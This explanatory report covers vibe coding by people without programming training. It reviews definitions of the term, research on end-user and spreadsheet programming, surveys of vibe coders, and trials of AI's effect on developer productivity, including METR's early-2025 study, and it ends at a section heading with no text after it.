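# Vibe coding by people without programming training: who does it, and its effects on productivity, skill and code quality

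## What vibe coding is and how its effects are measured

Vibe coding is making software by describing it to an AI system in plain language, trying out the result and asking for changes, without reading the code. The term dates from February 2025. Both professional programmers and people who have never written code do it.

Suppose an office manager wants a web page where colleagues can book either of two meeting rooms. She describes it in a sentence or two to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. The agent drafts a short plan, creates separate files for the page's layout and behaviour and a small database for the bookings, then runs a command to start the page. The command fails with an error message, so the agent edits a line, runs the command again and reports that the page is ready. She books a room, then books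 the same room for the same hour under another name, and the page accepts both bookings. She tells the agent that the page lets two people book the same room at once. The agent adds a check to the code that saves bookings and restarts the page. She repeats her test, and the page refuses the second booking.

She never sees the code, so she does not know that the new check compares only starting times and would accept both a booking from ten to eleven and another starting at half past ten. She also does not know where the page keeps her colleagues' names, or whether someone outside the office could read them. She knows the program only from using it, and will find only the faults that her own tests trigger.

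*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, describes vibe coding as a cycle of intent, generation, evaluation and refinement, repeated until the result meets the goal. The sources it reviewed disagree about how much checking of the code belongs in that cycle.

### The dispute over the term

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and an experienced programmer, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X. He described it as a way to "forget that the code even exists". He dictated requests by voice, accepted every change the tool proposed and no longer read the diffs, the lists of changed lines. He sent error messages back to the model without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until the bug went away. He thought the method was not too bad for throwaway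 weekend projects.

Within weeks people were applying the term to any code that AI had helped to write. Simon Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, objected and defined it strictly as building software with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that generates text and code, "without reviewing the code it writes". If a developer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to somebody else, Willison counts the work as ordinary software development, even if the model wrote all of it. Martin Fowler (2026) makes the same distinction in *Vibe Coding*. Many programmers now let models write all their code but still review it and care about its structure, which Fowler calls agentic programming. Karpathy has since drawn a similar distinction. In a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he describes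 vibe coding as raising the minimum that everyone can do in software, and agentic engineering as maintaining the quality standards of professional work.

Everyday usage has not followed them. Collins Dictionary chose "vibe coding" as its word of the year for 2025. Its definition, reproduced in Kolirin (2025), *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year*, covers any use of AI, prompted by natural language, to assist with writing code. A professional who asks a chatbot for one function and checks every line of it would qualify. *What is vibe coding and why does it get so much hate?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the practice as more about letting AI deal with small problems during the work than about letting it build software from scratch, which is nearly the reverse of what Karpathy described. The BBC's *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins Dictionary* (2025) presented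 it mainly as a way for people who never learnt to code to make simple apps. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, calls it a "suitcase term" that people apply to both weekend hacks and disciplined engineering.

The strict definition also has a problem, because it covers both people who choose not to read code and people who cannot. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admits to no longer reading every line that agents write, even for software that other people will depend on. Taken literally, the 2025 definition counts some of that work as vibe coding. But Willison has 25 years of experience, knows which requests an agent handles reliably and can read the code when something breaks, which the office manager cannot do.

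A study's definition of vibe coding determines which people and practices it includes. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, accepted any session that the programmer described as vibe coding. They gathered 35 videos from YouTube and Twitch in spring 2025 and analysed five of them closely. The programmers scanned the generated code and sometimes edited it by hand, so much of the footage would not count under the strict definition. Sarkar and Drosos concluded that vibe coding still requires programming expertise. That may well be right, but everyone in their sample had such expertise, so the study could hardly have shown otherwise.

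In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, by contrast, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) hid the code completely. They built their own platform, which showed a chat window beside the running app, and blurred the live stream of the model's output. They reasoned that if participants could see the code, some would edit it through the chat, and the score would then partly measure traditional programming. They used the strict definition of vibe coding, but their participants were university-level students, many of whom may know some programming.

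To compare sources that disagree, Siddeeq and colleagues used a minimum definition of vibe coding, in which a person states the intent mainly in natural language and a model generates and revises the code. The definition does not specify how much the code is reviewed. They judged that 146 of the 266 sources dealt directly with the practice. When they counted only those, support weakened for four of the six ways the literature describes vibe coding. Only 58 of the 146 were empirical studies or evaluations of tools, and most of the rest were experience reports and opinion pieces.

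Including developers who review their code in an average probably raises the measured quality, because they catch some faults, and lowers the measured speed, because reviewing takes time. The average is therefore a poor guide to how an untrained user such as the office manager will fare.

### Autocomplete, chatbots and agents

The studies also differ in the tools they tested. Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines while a developer types, came first. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates the first widely adopted product, GitHub Copilot, to June 2022. Autocomplete is of little use to someone who cannot start a line of code or tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

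A chatbot such as ChatGPT, released that November, takes a request in ordinary language and returns code as text. With a basic chatbot, the person still has to put the code in the right file, run it and copy any error message back into the chat. Some chatbots later removed these steps for small programs. Willison names Claude Artifacts as an early example. It runs the generated code inside the browser, in a locked-down area where the code can do little harm but also cannot fetch data from other sites.

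*A complete Agentic Engineering glossary* (Ricciuti, 2026) defines an agent as a program that calls a language model in a loop and can perform certain operations itself, such as reading and writing files. The loop let the office manager's agent recover from its own error before she knew about it. Demirer and colleagues distinguish agents that work alongside the developer in real time from agents that work on a task separately and return when it is finished. The difference is smaller for someone who does not read code, since she judges the work of both kinds by running it.

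### Speed, learning and software worth keeping

People who argue about whether vibe coding "works" are often answering different questions.

One measure is whether a task gets done faster. For a trained developer, this means comparing the time a task takes with AI to the time it takes without. That comparison barely exists for the office manager, because without the agent she would not have built the page at all. Her alternatives were a shared spreadsheet or a request to the IT department, and a percentage speed-up measured on professionals does not show how using the agent compares with either.

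Researchers can test whether people learn anything from vibe coding by taking the AI away and asking them to explain, write or repair some code. Willison expects some newcomers to become keen on programming and go on to be proficient developers. How quickly they finished their first app doesn't show whether they will, because a person could build ten booking pages without learning what a database is.

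Another measure is whether the software is worth keeping. Maintenance, which means fixing, updating, extending and securing a program after it first runs, can account for most of its cost. Shortcuts in the code that make this work slower or riskier are called technical debt. Quality has also become harder to judge from outside. Willison points out that a hundred saved changes, good documentation and thorough tests used to be evidence that a project was made with care, but an agent can now produce all of that in half an hour. Willison would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks.

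Researchers mostly measure output by counting records from professional development, such as commits, pull requests and releases. Suppose a colleague in IT takes over the booking page and moves it to GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together. She has an agent fix the fault with overlapping bookings and saves the change with a one-line description. This saved change is a commit, which she can reverse later. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version, so that someone else can inspect it first. After several merges, she creates a release by packaging the code as version 1.1 with a list of what is new. One release can contain many commits, so twice as many commits need not mean that users get twice as much. The office manager's original page might appear in none of these counts. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data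 do not cover software that companies keep for internal use.

Two further measures describe the code itself. Code complexity is a score, based on the code's structure, for how hard the code is for a person to follow. Suppose the page checks whether the room is free, whether the day is a working day and whether the visitor is on the staff. Under one common scoring method, three such conditions in a row add three points, while three nested inside one another add six, because a reader has to remember the outer conditions while reading the inner ones. A static-analysis warning marks a possible fault that a program finds by inspecting code without running it. The program might warn that the page copies whatever a visitor types as a name straight into a database command, which could let an attacker type a command instead. The warning can be a false alarm if other code already cleans the text.

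Neither measure would have caught the office manager's bug. A check that compares only starting times is wrong, but its code is short, simple and contains nothing suspicious.

### Study designs

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own projects in advance, then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". This should divide hard and easy tasks about equally between the two groups. If their average times differ by more than chance would produce, that suggests AI caused the difference.

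Researchers often can't randomise who uses a tool, because people or projects have already chosen. They then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change in a control group. Suppose projects that adopt an agent go from 20 commits a week to 30, while similar projects without one go from 20 to 24. The estimated effect is 10 minus 4, or 6 commits a week. This assumes that the adopters would also have risen by 4 without the agent, which is known as the parallel trends assumption. A team that installs an agent in the same week that it starts a big new product breaks this assumption. Demirer and colleagues guard against this by matching each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. They take the match from the same week one year earlier, because developers who look like non-adopters today may be using AI privately.

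A tool's usage logs record what people did with it. They can cover very large numbers of people, including those without programming training, but they do not show what the same people would have managed without the tool, and researchers often have to guess a user's occupation from the conversation. Researchers can use surveys to ask about motives and backgrounds that the logs do not contain, though METR warns that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

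### Reading the numbers

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved an estimate. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Suppose a trial estimates the time saved with AI at 10%, with a 95% interval from 25% saved to 5% lost. That interval includes zero, so the researchers can't rule out that the AI made no difference. More participants or tasks would usually narrow it.

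A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a study of 550 children in which intelligence and writing scores had a strong correlation of 0.77. This doesn't show that one causes the other, since a third factor such as schooling could raise both. Thorgeirsson and colleagues gave their own participants a separate reasoning test for the same reason, because the effects of general ability could otherwise be mistaken for the effects of programming knowledge.

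Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups in units of the spread within them:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If one group averages 70 points on a test, the other averages 62, and the standard deviation is 16, then d is 8/16, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the higher group beat the lower group's average, so the two groups still overlap heavily.

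None of these figures is corrected for selection effects, which distort results when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in METR's later trial said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR considers its estimate of the speed-up likely too low. Surveys of people without training can easily overstate the benefit instead, because someone who gave up on building an app is unlikely to answer questions about the apps people have built.

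## From spreadsheets to AI agents: why people without training build software

People without programming training were writing programs, mostly in spreadsheets, decades before AI could do it for them. Researchers call this end-user programming, which Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011) define in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* as programming mainly for one's own use rather than the public's. A teacher who builds a spreadsheet to track test scores is programming, because her formulas will also work on scores she has not entered yet.

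The definition of end-user programming depends on what a program is for, not on how skilled its author is. A professional developer who writes a quick script for herself is doing end-user programming, and will probably test it less than she would a product. When the teacher shares her spreadsheet with the rest of the school, she moves away from end-user programming, because the spreadsheet then has to work for colleagues with other needs. Ko and colleagues treat the difference between end-user and professional programming as a matter of degree.

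Estimates of how many people do this are rough. In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted 55 million end-user programmers in the United States by 2005. According to *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, his figure counted people who used computers in businesses, whether or not they programmed. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) gives a later estimate of 80 million people using computers at work in 2005 and 90 million by 2012. Ko and colleagues cite a narrower projection that more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets and databases at work in 2012, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Not all of the 55 million wrote formulas, but even if only one in ten did, they would have outnumbered the professionals by nearly two to one.

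### What each tool made easier

A spreadsheet removes most of what makes ordinary programming hard to start. The user types a formula into a cell, sees the result immediately and never has to decide how a whole program should fit together. But she still has to get the logic right, and a wrong formula usually produces a plausible number. This is a silent failure, meaning that the program runs without an error message but gives a wrong result.

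Low-code tools extended this approach beyond tables of numbers, letting users arrange ready-made parts on a screen and type little or no code. Ko and colleagues describe two early examples. Yahoo Pipes let people combine and filter news feeds from websites, and Apple's Automator let them chain actions in several Mac applications. Each offered a fixed set of operations, so anyone who needed another had to do without it or learn to program.

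In interviews that Ko and colleagues cite, people who wanted to build web applications could picture simple interactive ones but could not imagine how to make them work. A coding agent removes this barrier by building the application from a description, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of operations. The description doesn't have to be in English. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a professor of primary-school studies who does not program wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google AI Studio build the app, tested it and corrected its bugs. The tool made significant mistakes. The professor is also a co-author of the study and a skilled user of other software, so her success shows that this is possible but is little evidence of how typical it is.

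The user still has to know what she wants to build. *Software as Content* (2026) calls this "product intent" and argues that it limits vibe coding to people who already think in terms of software. This limit helps its case for a rival design, in which small applications appear as a by-product of ordinary conversation with an AI, but older research suggests that the problem is real. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* describes office workers who often retyped figures when moving them between two applications, because the applications used different number formats. A programmer would see a use for a conversion script, but the workers may not have realized that software could do the task.

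She also still has to find out whether the result is right, and the research on spreadsheets shows how badly people do this.

### Errors that spreadsheet users missed

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collected seven audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. The auditors found errors in only 24% of the 367 spreadsheets, but the largest audit, of 273 spreadsheets, reported only errors big enough to require extra tax payments. The audits from 1997 onwards generally used better methods, and 91% of the 54 spreadsheets in them had errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives 94% for its own collection of studies.

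Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, warns that such figures are hard to interpret because auditors disagree about what counts as a significant error. They may also be auditing spreadsheets that were already under suspicion, or important ones that had already been checked carefully.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the task and know the right answer. In the experiments that Panko reviewed, about 1,000 people built 1,170 spreadsheets. About 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

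People made few mistakes per cell, but the mistakes add up. Pryor gives the formula. If a proportion p of formulas contains an error, and a spreadsheet has n different formulas, then:

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n different formulas has probability p of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a spreadsheet with 100 different formulas and an error rate of 1%, that chance is 63%. With an error rate of 3.9%, the average per cell in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, it is 98%.

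Practice seems to have helped less than expected. One experiment compared three groups, made up of undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it, and found no significant difference in their error rates. But the experienced group had only 17 members, and 24% of their spreadsheets had errors, compared with 35% in the other groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. The evidence of overconfidence is clearer. In another experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made a mistake, but 86% of participants had made one.

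Many people check a spreadsheet by judging whether the results look reasonable, which Panko considers ineffective. Even people who inspected spreadsheets cell by cell, working alone, caught only about half of the errors.

The office manager also relies on looking at the results to check her booking page. She may well share spreadsheet users' overconfidence, but their error rates don't apply to her page, because an AI writes the code and makes different mistakes from a person typing formulas.

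Small personal tools also often become important. Panko cites a study that rated 46% of one organisation's 402 non-trivial spreadsheets as important or very important to the organisation. Ko and colleagues mention a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in a spreadsheet formula.

### Why so many small needs went unmet

People without training build software because their other options are impractical. Burnett and Scaffidi point out in *End-User Development* that people's tasks, and therefore their software needs, can change yearly, monthly or even daily. Professional developers can't keep up because they know too little about each user's work and their development processes are too slow. Learning to program isn't worth the effort for most of these users either.

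Suppose a clerk spends ten minutes a week, or less than nine hours a year, copying figures from emails into a table. If she needs 100 hours to learn enough programming to automate the task, she will not get her time back for more than eleven years. Paying a developer for two days' work would hardly make more sense. If she can get a working script from an agent in three hours, she gets the time back in 18 weeks.

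Alan Blackwell, one of Ko's co-authors, developed a model of this decision called attention investment. Before automating something, a person weighs, though not necessarily consciously, the perceived benefits, the expected pay-off, the attention they think it will take and the perceived risks. One risk is that the program will malfunction, which could make it useless or even harmful. Testing and debugging reduce that risk, but they take attention too. On this view, a person who skips careful planning or testing may have judged, perhaps correctly, that it would take more attention than the task is worth.

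An agent makes the program much easier to write, but the clerk still has to decide which cases to test and what the right answers are. If she can't read the code, the risk may be higher than with formulas she wrote herself. Agents will therefore probably lead people to build many more small tools without testing each one more carefully.

As with the office manager's page, the alternative is often no tool at all, so flaws are more tolerable than in a professional product. A clumsy script that saves the clerk eight hours a year is better than nothing, but one that silently copies the wrong figures is still unacceptable, because her colleagues may act on them.

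Ko and colleagues found that people who program at home seldom do it for efficiency. Hobbyists often tinker with technology without a definite goal and work out what they want by seeing what they can do.

### Practitioners' accounts from 2025

The first systematic evidence on why people vibe code came from what they had written about it online. For *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) searched Google for blog posts, forum threads, news articles and reports. They kept 101 of 154 sources and extracted 518 passages, each about a motive, an experience, an opinion of the code or a way of checking it.

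Of the 140 passages about motives, 62% were about speed. Another 14% were about access, meaning people could now build things they had lacked the skills to build, and 11% were about learning and experimenting. Some of the access passages came from workplaces, where analysts and policy staff had made automations and public-facing forms without waiting for their IT departments.

In the same sources, people mostly knew they were trading quality for speed and thought it was worth it. Among passages about the experience, 64% described quick success, sometimes as "magical", while 11% described projects that broke down or were abandoned. Among the 114 passages on quality, 68% described the code as fast but flawed, and only 3% as clean and well made.

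Of the passages about checking code, 36% described skipping it, 18% trusting the code without verification, and 10% leaving the checks to the AI. Another 29% described careful testing or editing by hand.

Fawzy and colleagues concluded that vibe coding is creating a class of "vulnerable developers", who can build a product but can't debug it. When something breaks, they paste the error message back into the tool and accept whatever it produces. If that fails several times, they have no other way to fix the problem. They may also deploy software with security holes they don't know about. A professional who accepts a flaw to save time can usually fix it later, but a vulnerable developer may never be able to.

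The argument is plausible, and several of the accounts illustrate it, but the percentages describe passages, not people. Fawzy and colleagues misstate this when they write that about 14% of vibe coders are motivated by access. One enthusiastic blogger could supply several passages, and some passages came from journalists commenting on other people's work. The selection rules also affected the results on checking. To count as vibe coding, an account had to show behaviour such as using AI-generated code with few edits or little testing, and the researchers excluded accounts of experienced developers who supervised the AI carefully. The 36% is therefore not an estimate of how many people skip checks. People who write about their projects online are also probably more technical than most, which may be why speed came up as a motive far more often than access.

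### A survey of 162 vibe coders

The same researchers, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, then questioned vibe coders directly for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026). They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After removing incomplete and implausibly fast responses, they had 162 participants from more than 20 countries, with 54 in each of three groups. Non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming. Novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and professionals had written, maintained or reviewed code as part of a job, research or formal development work.

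Non-developers used vibe coding mostly outside work. 65% used it for hobbies or creative projects and 28% for work, compared with 35% and 69% of professionals. More non-developers had made small scripts and creative projects than web or mobile apps, which 31.5% had made. Their main tool was ChatGPT, which 78% used. Only 2% used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so the survey probably describes people working with chatbots more than people handing whole tasks to an agent.

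Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's median, the middle answer when the group's answers are sorted. The last column shows whether the differences among the three groups were statistically significant.

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can build software I could not have built otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
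| I vibe code mainly to save time | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| I use it to learn new languages or frameworks | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| I let the AI write most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| I prompt, review and refine in a dialogue | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| I provide detailed context, such as data or examples | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| I plan tasks before prompting | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| I test or review code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
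| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| The code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 | No |

The answers on motives fit the economic argument. Non-developers agreed most strongly that vibe coding let them build what they otherwise could not, and the groups differed more on this item than on any other. All groups wanted to save time, so that motive does not distinguish people without training. Non-developers were also less interested than novices in using vibe coding to learn about programming. Most of them apparently want the software and do not plan to become developers.

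They were more likely than either other group to leave most of the code to the AI, and less likely to give it examples, data or files. This may be due more to a lack of knowledge than a lack of effort, because people can hardly supply information they don't know the agent needs.

All the groups tended to agree that the code is useful for quick prototypes and sometimes clean and well structured, but often flawed. When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging, and more likely than either other group to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never did.

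People at every level of experience know that AI-generated code may be faulty, but those with less experience are less able to do anything about it. Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception–action gap. They describe vibe coding as "partially democratising" because it spreads the ability to make software more widely than the ability to evaluate it.

The paper presents the gap as a hypothesis, for good reasons. Participants reported their own behaviour, and the study did not test whether they could find faults. A non-developer who agrees that AI code is fragile may be repeating what she has read. The item on careful checking combined testing with reviewing, so someone who clicked through an app for five minutes and someone who read every line could both agree with it. With 54 people per group, the survey could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger differences, so the groups' similar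 views of quality may hide smaller ones.

The groups also overlapped a good deal. Group membership explained about 11% of the variation in answers about building things that would otherwise be impossible, and about 7% for giving up on code. About 46% of non-developers said they never code without vibe coding, which implies that more than half sometimes do. People's ratings of their own experience also changed. The researchers asked people to classify themselves twice, about four weeks apart, and could match 96 of the 162 to their earlier answers. Of those 96, 25 (26%) chose a different group the second time. Most of them moved towards the novice group, and only one person moved between non-developer and professional. The contrast between non-developers and professionals is therefore fairly reliable, but the line between non-developers and novices is unclear.

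A further analysis suggests that practice matters more than which group people belong to. Fawzy and colleagues compared the groups again, adjusting for how long people had vibe coded, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without it. The groups then no longer differed significantly in checking and debugging. Each step up the scale of hours spent coding without vibe coding went with about 15% higher odds of checking more often and 15% lower odds of prompting again instead of debugging. None of the measures clearly predicted who gave up on code they could not understand.

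This may be good news for non-developers who want to improve, since they can practise. But the survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that coding by hand makes people check more. Careful people may just be more willing to code by hand. Vibe coding more each week may not help much if what counts is practice without the AI. Weekly hours spent vibe coding did not significantly predict any of the three behaviours.

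### How professionals keep control

Many professionals use the same tools differently. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) at UC San Diego and Cornell studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. The researchers watched 13 work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025.

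All eleven developers whom Huang watched adding features controlled the design, either by writing a plan or by revising the agent's draft. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Non-developers in Fawzy's survey also said they planned before prompting, and their median answer was the same as that of professionals. For them, planning may mean listing features, while one of the developers Huang watched told the agent which functions to change.

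Nine of the 13 developers, all working on tasks in their own field, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, who were working outside their field, let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they still watched what it was doing. Two refused to let it install software packages, and one used a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step, to find out why the code misbehaved. The last developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain how the existing system worked. The paper's title is thus a little too strong, because some professionals came close to vibe coding when they worked outside their field. They did, however, have skills to fall back on that an untrained person lacks.

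The survey respondents saw more need for control on complex tasks. Thirty-three called agents suitable for simple tasks and one disagreed, but only three called them suitable for complex tasks, while 16 called them unsuitable. Twelve said that agents could not replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said that they could. Yet on average the respondents enjoyed working with agents much more than working without them, and Huang and colleagues had recruited them through their activity on AI-related GitHub projects.

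Huang and colleagues give four reasons why professionals avoid vibe coding. Professionals care about principles of software engineering that are hard to instil fully in an agent. They build software that other people depend on. Their projects have fixed requirements and existing code, which leave little room for improvising, and an agent lacks the professionals' background knowledge. When an agent's solution fails in an unfamiliar area, repairing it can take a long time.

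Most of these reasons apply less to a non-developer making something for herself. She has no existing code to protect and often no other users, and she can discard a failed project. Vibe coding may be sensible for her even if it would be reckless for a bank. That changes when she uses it for work and colleagues start to rely on the result, because she then has some of a professional developer's responsibilities without the means to meet them. In Fawzy's survey, 28% of the non-developers used vibe coding for work.

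The professionals' habits may change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agents have improved since their study and may need less line-by-line review, but they still expect human supervision to be necessary. Some experienced developers, such as Simon Willison, already control agents less closely. The observed developers also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. In Fawzy's survey of professionals who already vibe coded, fewer than half said they always check.

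Professionals can still intervene when something breaks. Huang and colleagues cite a study of livestreamed vibe coding in which non-professionals struggled to debug, including one who pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the tool.

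## 2022 to early 2026: does AI make trained developers faster?

Most research on AI and programming speed has studied trained developers, and its results have changed with the tools. Autocomplete raised output in company trials. In early 2025, chatbots and early agents slowed experts down on projects they knew well. By the end of that year, agents were probably making developers faster, but METR could no longer measure by how much because many developers did not want to work without them.

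### Autocomplete at three companies

The largest trials tested assistants that suggest code completions. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave an assistant to a random selection of its developers. Across all 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks.

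The standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move the estimate, was 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from roughly 6% to 46%. Results also varied between companies. Autocomplete probably helped, but the trials don't show whether the benefit was small or very large.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the tasks were pull requests. A developer who splits her work into smaller pieces will complete more pull requests without getting more done. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task. In one that Becker and colleagues describe, developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. But the models' training data probably included many such servers, and most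 professional work is quite different.

Less experienced developers in the company trials were more likely to use the assistant and gained more from it. This may be because suggestions save junior developers from looking up things that senior ones know by heart. A later study found almost the opposite for people with no experience, although the trials seem to imply that they would gain the most.

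### Beginners who used AI more and gained less

That study, by Simone Daniotti and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2026 and covers code written up to the end of 2024. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, the team analysed more than 30 million Python contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%. By the end of 2024, AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6%, but all of the gain came from experienced programmers.

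Nobody had labelled the code as human or AI-written, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Who is using AI to code?*, an earlier version of the study. They took functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers trained the classifier on these matched pairs. Given one function of each kind, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The researchers then compared each developer's commits in quarters when she used more AI with her commits in quarters when she used less, after removing trends that affected everyone.

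The two studies disagree about who benefits, and several differences in design could explain why. The companies chose at random who got the tool, whereas Daniotti and colleagues studied developers who chose for themselves whether to use AI. Comparing a developer with herself removes lasting differences between people, but a beginner may turn to AI mainly in the months when her work is hardest. Her commits would then understate how much AI helped. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their design is not ideal for identifying cause and effect.

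"Less experienced" also means different things across studies. A junior developer at Microsoft has assigned work and colleagues who can help. The earlier version of Daniotti's study measured experience by years on GitHub, so its newcomers could include students, hobbyists and veterans who had kept their code elsewhere.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Daniotti and colleagues counted commits to public projects, which don't increase when a student uses AI to finish an exercise sooner and then stops working. They note that even in company field experiments, commits rose by only about 13.6%, roughly half the increase in completed tasks.

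The gap between 26% and 3.6% partly reflects how much people used AI. Daniotti's 3.6% describes developers who still wrote most of their code by hand. When the researchers scaled laboratory speed-ups of 21% to 55% down to a 30% share of AI-written code, they got gains of 6.3% to 16.5%. Classifier errors probably lower their own estimate further by blurring the difference between heavy and light users.

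The company trials are better evidence than Daniotti's study that autocomplete caused a gain. But the study is a good reason not to assume that beginners outside companies gain too. Neither the trials nor the study included people who could not write code at all.

### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR measured time rather than output. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits each. The projects were around ten years old and averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

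Developers listed real work that their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split into tasks of about two hours or less. Before knowing whether AI would be allowed, they forecast how long each task would take with and without it. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The ban on the other tasks covered all generative AI, including AI autocomplete.

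She recorded her screen while she worked and submitted the result as a pull request, which another developer usually reviewed. She then made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported her total time. Because that total included the changes, fast but sloppy work would have added to her time during the review.

Becker and colleagues defined the effect as:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

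Across the 246 tasks, of which 136 allowed AI and 110 did not, developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for that.

### Why AI slowed the experts down

The slowdown is odd, since developers could ignore the AI whenever it didn't help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

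One of the five factors in the slowdown is over-optimism, since developers who believe that AI saves time will keep using it when it doesn't. Another is that the developers in the study knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. But one developer, who had never used a certain feature of Git (a tool for managing versions of code), estimated that AI had saved him three hours.

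The size and complexity of the projects also seem to have hurt the AI's performance, and it sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. It lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay for older software to keep working. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. 75% of developers said they read every line it wrote, and developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output.

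The researchers found little sign that the experiment itself had produced the result. Cheating was rare, developers mostly used leading models, and other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown. Developers who were used to an editor like Cursor were also slower.

Inexperience with AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. However, in a reply that Willison published, the trial's team accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not test. They also raised a problem with testing very experienced AI users, who may have become worse at programming without AI. That would increase the measured speed-up even if the AI were no better.

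The study had so few developers that comparisons between subgroups are rough, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. They also say the results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Felt speed and measured speed

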